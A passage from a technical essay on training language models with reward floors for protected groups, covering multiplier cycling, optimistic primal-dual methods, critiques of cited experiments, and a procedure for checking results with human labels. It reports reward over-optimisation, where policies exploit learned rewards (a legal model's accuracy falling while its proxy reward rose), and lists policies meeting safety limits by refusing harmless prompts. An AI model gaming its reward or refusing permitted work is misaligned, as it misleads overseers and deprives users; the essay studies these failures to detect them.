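Whoever chooses among these rows decides which group goes without its floor. Choosing the row that maximises J will favour the protected group whose preferences resemble the target population's, which is probably the group that needed a floor least.

Conflicting floors, unlike a single floor, require comparing one group's reward with another's. Doubling group B's reward scale, so that B is worth 2 and the floor is 0.8, doesn't change anyone's preferences, but the policy that minimises the worst shortfall then gives B 37% of the time instead of 35%. Minimising squared shortfalls has the same problem.

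Lowering one group's floor because another group also has one needs a separate justification, which can't come from the algorithm. The trainer can show which combinations are achievable, such as 0.4 for one group and 0.6 for the other, or 0.3 and 0.7, but the affected groups or someone accountable to them should choose. It would be better to agree on a rule for lowering floors before anyone knows who will lose by it. For example, a developer might rank the floors and meet a safety limit first.

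Relative floors, which require that each group do no worse than under the reference policy, can't conflict because the reference policy meets all of them. However, they don't guarantee any group an improvement.

### Why one-multiplier results do not carry over

With one floor, raising the multiplier never lowers the protected group's reward. Bisection and the convergence proof for gradient descent both rely on this.

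With two floors, a group's shortfall no longer shows whether its own multiplier should rise or fall. Group A starts above its floor of 0.7 with a multiplier of zero, then falls below it as group B's multiplier rises. Raising A's multiplier or lowering B's could then fix A's shortfall. Latham and Moharrami therefore say their single-multiplier convergence rates don't apply when m is greater than 1. The dual function is still convex, so gradient descent can minimise it, but bounding each group's shortfall after T steps needs a new analysis.

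The right multipliers may not be unique either. If two groups have the same rewards and the same floor, only the sum of their multipliers affects the policy. Latham and Moharrami's condition for strong convexity excludes such cases. It requires that no weighted combination of the constrained rewards is the same for every response to a prompt. Groups A and B fail this condition because their rewards always add up to 1.

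### Updates that circle the solution

So far the policy has been the exact Gibbs policy for each set of multipliers. When developers train a language model, they usually update the model and the multipliers together. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives a typical version for several constraints. At each step, the trainer samples responses, raises the multiplier of every objective whose average reward is below target, lowers the others (though never below zero), and then updates the model once using the weighted objectives.

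A simple problem shows what can go wrong. Let x stand for the policy and y for a multiplier, and suppose x tries to maximise the product xy while y tries to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of α, the updates are

x_{t+1} = x_t + α y_t,  y_{t+1} = y_t − α x_t.

Starting from (1, 0) with α = 0.3, the pair moves to (1, −0.3) and then to (0.91, −0.6). It circles the solution instead of approaching it, because each variable's update uses the other's previous value. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + α², so the path spirals outward. Li and colleagues prove the same for any number of variables.

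The average of all the points can still converge. If the trainer makes 10,000 updates with α = 0.01, the last point ends up 1.65 times as far from the solution as the first, but the average is within 0.03 of it. So even when the average is guaranteed to converge, the final model, which developers normally release, can be bad. Releasing the average would mean keeping every version of the model and choosing one at random for each request. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes two remedies.

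The first is to add a small penalty on large multipliers, along with an entropy term that keeps the policy from becoming deterministic. With a penalty of (τ/2)λ², the multiplier settles where the group is τλ short of its floor, which is 0.006 for λ = 0.6 and τ = 0.01. This is the same relaxation as the squared penalty on shortfalls, with β = 1/τ, so it makes training more stable but slightly weakens the guarantee. Ding and colleagues note that tightening the constraint by a suitable amount can remove the violation from the final policy.

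### The optimistic primal-dual method

Their second remedy, optimism, updates each variable using a prediction of the other's next value. In the simple problem, the update for x uses 2y_t − y_{t−1}, the current y plus its latest change, and the update for y uses x in the same way. With α = 0.3, the squared distance from the solution shrinks by about 10% per step instead of growing by 9%. After 50 updates, the distance is 0.08 times its starting value, compared with 8.6 times for the ordinary method.

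Li and colleagues adapt this idea to preference training with any number of constraints. Their method keeps an actual policy with its multipliers and a predicted policy with its own. Each round has four steps:

1. Predict the next policy by improving the actual policy for the last predicted multipliers, with an extra KL penalty on the size of the move.
2. Predict the next multipliers from the surpluses and shortfalls of the last predicted policy.
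3. Update the actual policy, starting from its current position, for the newly predicted multipliers.
4. Update the actual multipliers from the surpluses and shortfalls of the newly predicted policy.

Their main theorem concerns ideal policies, which can give each response any probability. It states that the final policy's KL divergence from the best one, plus the squared error in the multipliers, shrinks by a constant factor ρ each round. With the recommended settings,

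ρ = max{ 3√m·R / (3√m·R + β), √m·R / (2√m·R + β), 50/63 },

where R is the largest absolute reward, after subtracting the floors from the constrained rewards, and β is the KL weight. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, reducing the error a thousandfold would take about 210 rounds with one constraint and 660 with ten.

This rate can't be right in general, because ρ doesn't depend on how much the constrained reward varies between responses. Suppose we rescale group B's reward so that response B is worth 0.01 and the floor is 0.004. This changes only the reward's units, but at β = 1 the correct multiplier is now 59.5 instead of 0.595. The recommended settings let the multiplier rise by at most 0.0007 per round, so reaching 59.5 from zero takes about 90,000 rounds, whereas the theorem implies that 100 rounds bring it within 0.001 of the correct value. The proof mistakenly sets a constant to 3/4 in an inequality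 that holds only if the constant is at least 1. The theorem also refers to a single best set of multipliers, which may not exist when there are several constraints.

Ding and colleagues proved earlier that the last policy of their optimistic method converges for constrained Markov decision processes with one constraint, at a rate that depends on the problem. They say that the theory extends to several constraints. So there is good reason to expect optimistic methods to stop the cycling, but there is no general bound on how many rounds are needed.

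For a language model with trained weights, Li and colleagues claim only that the final policy reaches a neighbourhood of the solution. Its size depends on the error in each update and on 1/p_min, where p_min is the smallest probability the model gives any response. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Even if update errors changed log-probabilities by only a millionth on average, the bound would exceed a trillion. The result also relies on the faulty proof and assumes that strong duality holds for the trained model, which Slater's condition doesn't ensure.

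### What the experiments tested

Li and colleagues ran a small experiment with one prompt and two responses. The first response has a reward of 1 and the second has a reward of 0, but a constraint allows the first at most 30% of the time, which is its frequency under the reference policy. With β = 0.05 and both step sizes at 0.6, the optimistic method converged and the ordinary one did not.

The step size largely explains this result. Close to the solution, simultaneous ordinary updates spiral outward when both step sizes are 0.6, but converge when both are below about 0.24 because the KL penalty then damps the cycle. Updating the policy first, then using the new policy to update the multiplier, would also converge at 0.6 from a start near the solution. Optimism is useful because it lets the trainer take larger steps, but the ordinary method can also solve this problem.

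In the larger experiment, Li and colleagues trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, using the released Safe RLHF reward and cost models. To make the ordinary method unstable, they chose aggressive settings, with a multiplier step size of 0.5 (the original Safe RLHF runs used 0.01 to 0.04) and a policy learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored higher on both reward and safety, while the ordinary version ended with worse safety. A fairer comparison would have tuned the step sizes separately for each method. Li and colleagues also scored the results with the same reward and cost models they used for training.

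The version they trained applied the optimistic update only to the multiplier, replacing its latest gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}, and updated the policy with ordinary PPO. This makes the method easy to try for a developer who already runs Safe RLHF, since it requires storing only one extra number per constraint. But the experiment had a single constraint, so it doesn't show how the method behaves when several multipliers affect one another.

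A trainer with several floors can avoid most of the cycling by finding the multipliers before training, as MoCAN does. The trainer can also use the responses scored for that search to test whether the floors conflict before starting a training run.

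## Checking the result against what people in each group prefer

A policy that meets its floor according to a learned reward may still give the protected group less than the floor requires. Latham and Moharrami tested their method on human labels and on simulated preferences, and the two experiments provide very different kinds of evidence about whether this happens.

### The experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF

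In the PKU-SafeRLHF experiment described earlier, Latham and Moharrami maximised safety on about 74,000 training comparisons while requiring at least 70% of the available gain in helpfulness. The policy could only choose between the two recorded responses to each prompt.

| Learned score | Reference policy, training prompts | Trained policy, training prompts | Trained policy, test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
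| Safety | −1.900 | −1.603 | −1.604 |
| Helpfulness | −0.887 | −0.648 | −0.629 |
| Shortfall from the floor of −0.647 | 0.2394 | 0.0006 | 0.0000 |

The algorithm solved the problem it was given, and the scores on about 7,000 test examples were close to those in training. If the safety scores are accurate, a response that scores 0.30 higher wins about 57% of comparisons, so the improvement in safety is modest.

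The fall in the shortfall is a modest result, because any working optimiser with the same scores could have closed the gap. The starting value of 0.2394 is 70% of the available gain of 0.342, so a policy that always chose the response with the higher helpfulness score would have exceeded the floor by 0.103. The reported scores also omit two useful baselines. The score of the policy at λ = 0 would show how much the floor reduced safety, and the reference policy's score on the test prompts would show how far below the floor it started there.

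A more serious problem is that the same learned rewards both guided the policy and scored it. Suppose the helpfulness model overrates long answers. The policy will then produce them more often, and its helpfulness score will rise on both the training and test prompts. New prompts can't expose this error if the same model scores the answers. HC-RLHF's held-out safety test has the same weakness, because Chittepu and colleagues score it with their learned cost model.

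A better check needs no new data. Annotators also labelled the test pairs, so we could calculate how much probability each policy gives to the response they called more helpful. If this rose from 51% under the reference policy to 62% under the trained one, for example, we would have direct evidence of an improvement that doesn't depend on a reward model. This check would still cover only the recorded responses.

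Latham and Moharrami also used an unusual reference policy, built from Alpaca-7B's average log-probability per token. This makes the probabilities of the two responses much closer than they are under Alpaca-7B itself. For two responses of 100 tokens each, with averages of −1.0 and −1.2, this method gives probabilities of 55% and 45%, while Alpaca-7B's own odds would be about 485 million to one. The experiment therefore shows little about how far a real language model would have to move to meet the floor.

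The run also departed from the theorems by using a heuristic step size and an averaged multiplier λ. Because λ started at zero, its average was probably a little too low, which may explain the remaining shortfall of 0.0006. The labels also measure two criteria rather than the preferences of two groups.

### Why the theoretical bound doesn't help

The bound on the error in the helpfulness reward is too loose here to replace a direct check. With B = 116, the length of the longer fitted weight vector, γ_B is about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰¹, so the error limit stays at its cap of 232.

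The theorem would then allow a true shortfall almost a thousand times the estimated shortfall before training. With 768 features and the unspecified constant C set to 1, bringing the limit below the cap would take more than 10²⁰⁰ comparisons.

The weights are probably large because of the features. Each feature vector represents the prompt and response together, scaled to length 1, so two responses to the same prompt have similar vectors, and only large weights can produce a clear difference in reward. The true weight vector might be shorter than 116, but a trainer would need a reason from outside this fit to choose a smaller B.

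### The synthetic experiments

In the artificial problem described earlier, Latham and Moharrami knew the true rewards, so they could measure the true shortfall. They also varied the reference policy, which favoured responses that scored well on a mixture of the two rewards, with weight w on the target population's reward.

The initial violation was higher at w = 0.9, where the reference policy leaned towards the target population, than at w = 0.3, where it leaned towards the protected group. At all three values of w, both the violation and the loss of utility approached zero as the amount of data increased. This is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold.

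The experiment doesn't show how the method performs when its assumptions fail. The researchers gave the estimator the right features and used the true rewards to choose a floor that was binding and achievable. They also recalculated the floor for each w, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having better data about one group. A harder test would be to hide a feature that the protected group cares about and measure how far the group's true reward fell below its estimate.

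### What happens when a policy pursues a learned score

A language model that writes its own responses has much more room to exploit errors in a reward model than a policy limited to two responses per prompt. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues studied this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, the gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell, an effect called reward over-optimisation.

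Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the average gain in true reward is at most

v · √( 2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} ),

where v is the standard deviation of true rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. The number p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy can't raise the limit, and the policy risks exploiting errors instead.

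A small group's data supports a smaller KL divergence. With p = 1, the supported divergence is about 13.3 for 300,000 comparisons and about 8.7 for 3,000. With p = 0.001, the figures are 6.4 and 1.9. A policy has only one KL divergence, so the target population's data may justify a change that the protected group's data can't. The calculation assumes that each response's reward is independent, which is too pessimistic if a reward model can learn about one response from similar ones.

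In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best gold reward grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. Aouad and colleagues also used a gold model, which had 70 billion parameters, and they leave tests with human preferences for future work.

The decline can begin early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a legal reasoning model through 476 steps of reinforcement learning. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a low reading does not rule out a loss of accuracy. By the end, the model's answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations. On a set of 320 examples, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right.

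However, true reward doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a learned reward that is too high by the same amount for every response. It still ranks responses perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring response does no harm. But if the protected group's learned reward has this error, a policy that only just meets the group's floor under the learned reward will fall below it under the true reward.

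Errors in the two rewards can also combine. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied a system that removes responses a safety model rejects, then picks the remaining response with the highest reward. They sampled 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial test prompts and used a separate classifier to identify harmful responses that had passed the filter. When the system chose from 256 responses instead of one, the share of harmful selections rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. With a different reward model but the same responses and filter, it fell to 6.8%.

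The filter made the same mistakes in both runs, so the difference came from how the reward models ranked the responses that passed it. A floor on an average can fail for the same reason, even though it isn't a filter. If the protected group's reward model overrates a few responses, the damage depends on whether the target population's reward model also favours them. Measuring each model's accuracy separately won't show whether it does.

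The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the last. Offline training doesn't include new feedback, so checking the result afterwards matters more.

### Can a model judge stand in for the group?

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to judge responses instead. Some tell it to answer as a member of a particular group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments on a five-point scale. The researchers compared each model's probabilities for the five ratings with the ratings people in each group gave the same text.

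Without a profile, most models matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones, and college-educated annotators better than those with less education. For instruction-tuned models, the average gap between White and Black annotators was equivalent to moving 19% of the ratings by one point.

Giving a model a profile, such as telling it to answer as a Black annotator, often made its ratings match that group less well. With the Black profile, this happened in instruction-tuned models, especially on offensiveness. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than average, but the profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, yet a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The models seem to have applied a stereotype. Larger models matched people better overall but were no better at adopting a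 profile.

Occhipinti and colleagues studied ratings of existing texts, not choices between chatbot responses, and didn't test the largest current models. Still, their results are a good reason to test a model judge before using it to certify a group's welfare. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found a similar pattern in content moderation, where models profiled on three of its datasets agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa.

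Adding more judges may not help, because they can share the same errors. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, eight models voted for one of two responses or a tie, and the majority vote matched held-out human labels only 48% to 50% of the time. One small model trained on human preferences matched them 51% to 56% of the time.

Formatting can also mislead model judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that four of five model judges preferred responses with headings and bullet points more strongly than human readers did, but there were only two human readers.

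Model judges do better when the question is specific. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time on whether a response broke a stated rule, compared with 88.9% for pairs of human annotators. A model judge is therefore reasonable for counting refusals, but a poor substitute for asking members of a group which response they prefer.

### A checking procedure

A trainer who can collect labels after training, even if not during it, could check the result as follows:

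1. Before training, set aside some people as well as some prompts. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does this with the PRISM dataset, assigning 85% of users in each country to training and 15% to testing. Record the floor, the prompt types and the standard for passing at the same time, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.
2. Have the trained model and the reference model answer new prompts, and ask members of the protected group which response they prefer. Randomise the order and hide which model wrote which. Also ask whether each response is acceptable, because comparisons alone can't show whether the group has reached an absolute floor.
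3. Score the same responses with reward models fitted to labels from other people, preferably starting from a different language model. If these scores are much lower than the ones used in training, over-optimisation is likely. If they agree, the models may still share an error.
4. Report the results for each group and each type of prompt. Reward models aren't equally reliable everywhere: in *DualEval* (2026), one public model predicted people's choices 71% of the time for mathematics but only 57% for coding.
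5. Recalculate the average for other mixes of prompts, since the guarantee covers only the original mix. Then test new prompts written by members of the group, since reweighting can't cover subjects that were missing from the start.
6. Use model judges to extend the human results, after measuring their errors separately for each group. Suppose a judge prefers the new model in 56% of 10,000 comparisons. If people in the group label a random 1,000 of these and prefer it only 49% of the time, while the judge's figure for the same 1,000 is 56%, the best estimate for the full set is 49%.

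The second step can require thousands of labels. In the two-response example, a policy that gives B 40% of the time would win 47.7% of the protected group's comparisons against an even reference policy. It takes about 1,800 independent comparisons to reduce the margin of error to that 2.3-point difference from 50%. If each person labels 20 pairs and labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises to about 5,200 labels from 260 people.

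Dividing the results by prompt type makes each sample smaller and produces more false alarms. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model that estimates adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, then weights the results to match the census. Such models reduce noise by pulling small groups towards the overall average. This can hide the shortfall the trainer is looking for in a protected group, so the unadjusted results should appear as well.

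The group's average can also hide unsafe responses, because very safe ones offset them. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. One of the paper's starting models met the limit on average cost, yet nearly half its responses were unsafe according to the same cost model. Further training with the average constraint didn't fix this, but penalising only the positive costs reduced the number of unsafe responses.

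A trainer can use the same idea as a check by calculating how far the group falls below the floor on each prompt, counting any surplus as zero, and averaging the results. In the earlier example, the group gets 0.8 on one prompt and 0 on another, so its average just meets a floor of 0.4, but its average shortfall is 0.2. Members of the group should know how unevenly the policy meets their floor.

### Signs of failure

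Many problems leave signs in the training log or in a sample of responses. Most signs have more than one possible cause, so the last column suggests what to check next.

| Visible sign | Likely problem | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The multiplier stays at its upper limit and the group is still below its floor | The limit is too low, or no policy can meet the floor | Find the highest estimated reward the group could get |
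| The multiplier stays at zero | The floor has no effect, perhaps because its zero point is wrong | Ask group members whether the reference model's responses are acceptable |
| The multiplier and the shortfall rise and fall in turn | The policy and the multiplier are circling the solution | Reduce the step sizes, or update the policy more often between changes in λ |
| The training score rises while a separate reward model's score stays flat or falls | Over-optimisation | Compare earlier versions of the policy using human labels |
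| Refusals rise on harmless prompts | The policy is meeting a safety limit by refusing | Count refusals by group and subject |
| The average meets the floor but most prompts fall below it | A few prompts with high rewards are making up for the rest | Report the median and the average shortfall per prompt |
| Responses become longer or more heavily formatted | The reward model or judge favours style | Compare responses of similar length and format |
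| Model judges report a gain that group members don't | The judge doesn't share the group's preferences | Measure the judge's error on that group's own labels |
| Acceptability ratings split into very high and very low | The group contains people with opposing preferences | Look for subgroups, and consider separate floors |
| The result passes on the original prompts but fails on new ones | The mix of prompts has changed, or the reward model generalises poorly | Reweight the old results by prompt type, then collect labels on the new prompts |
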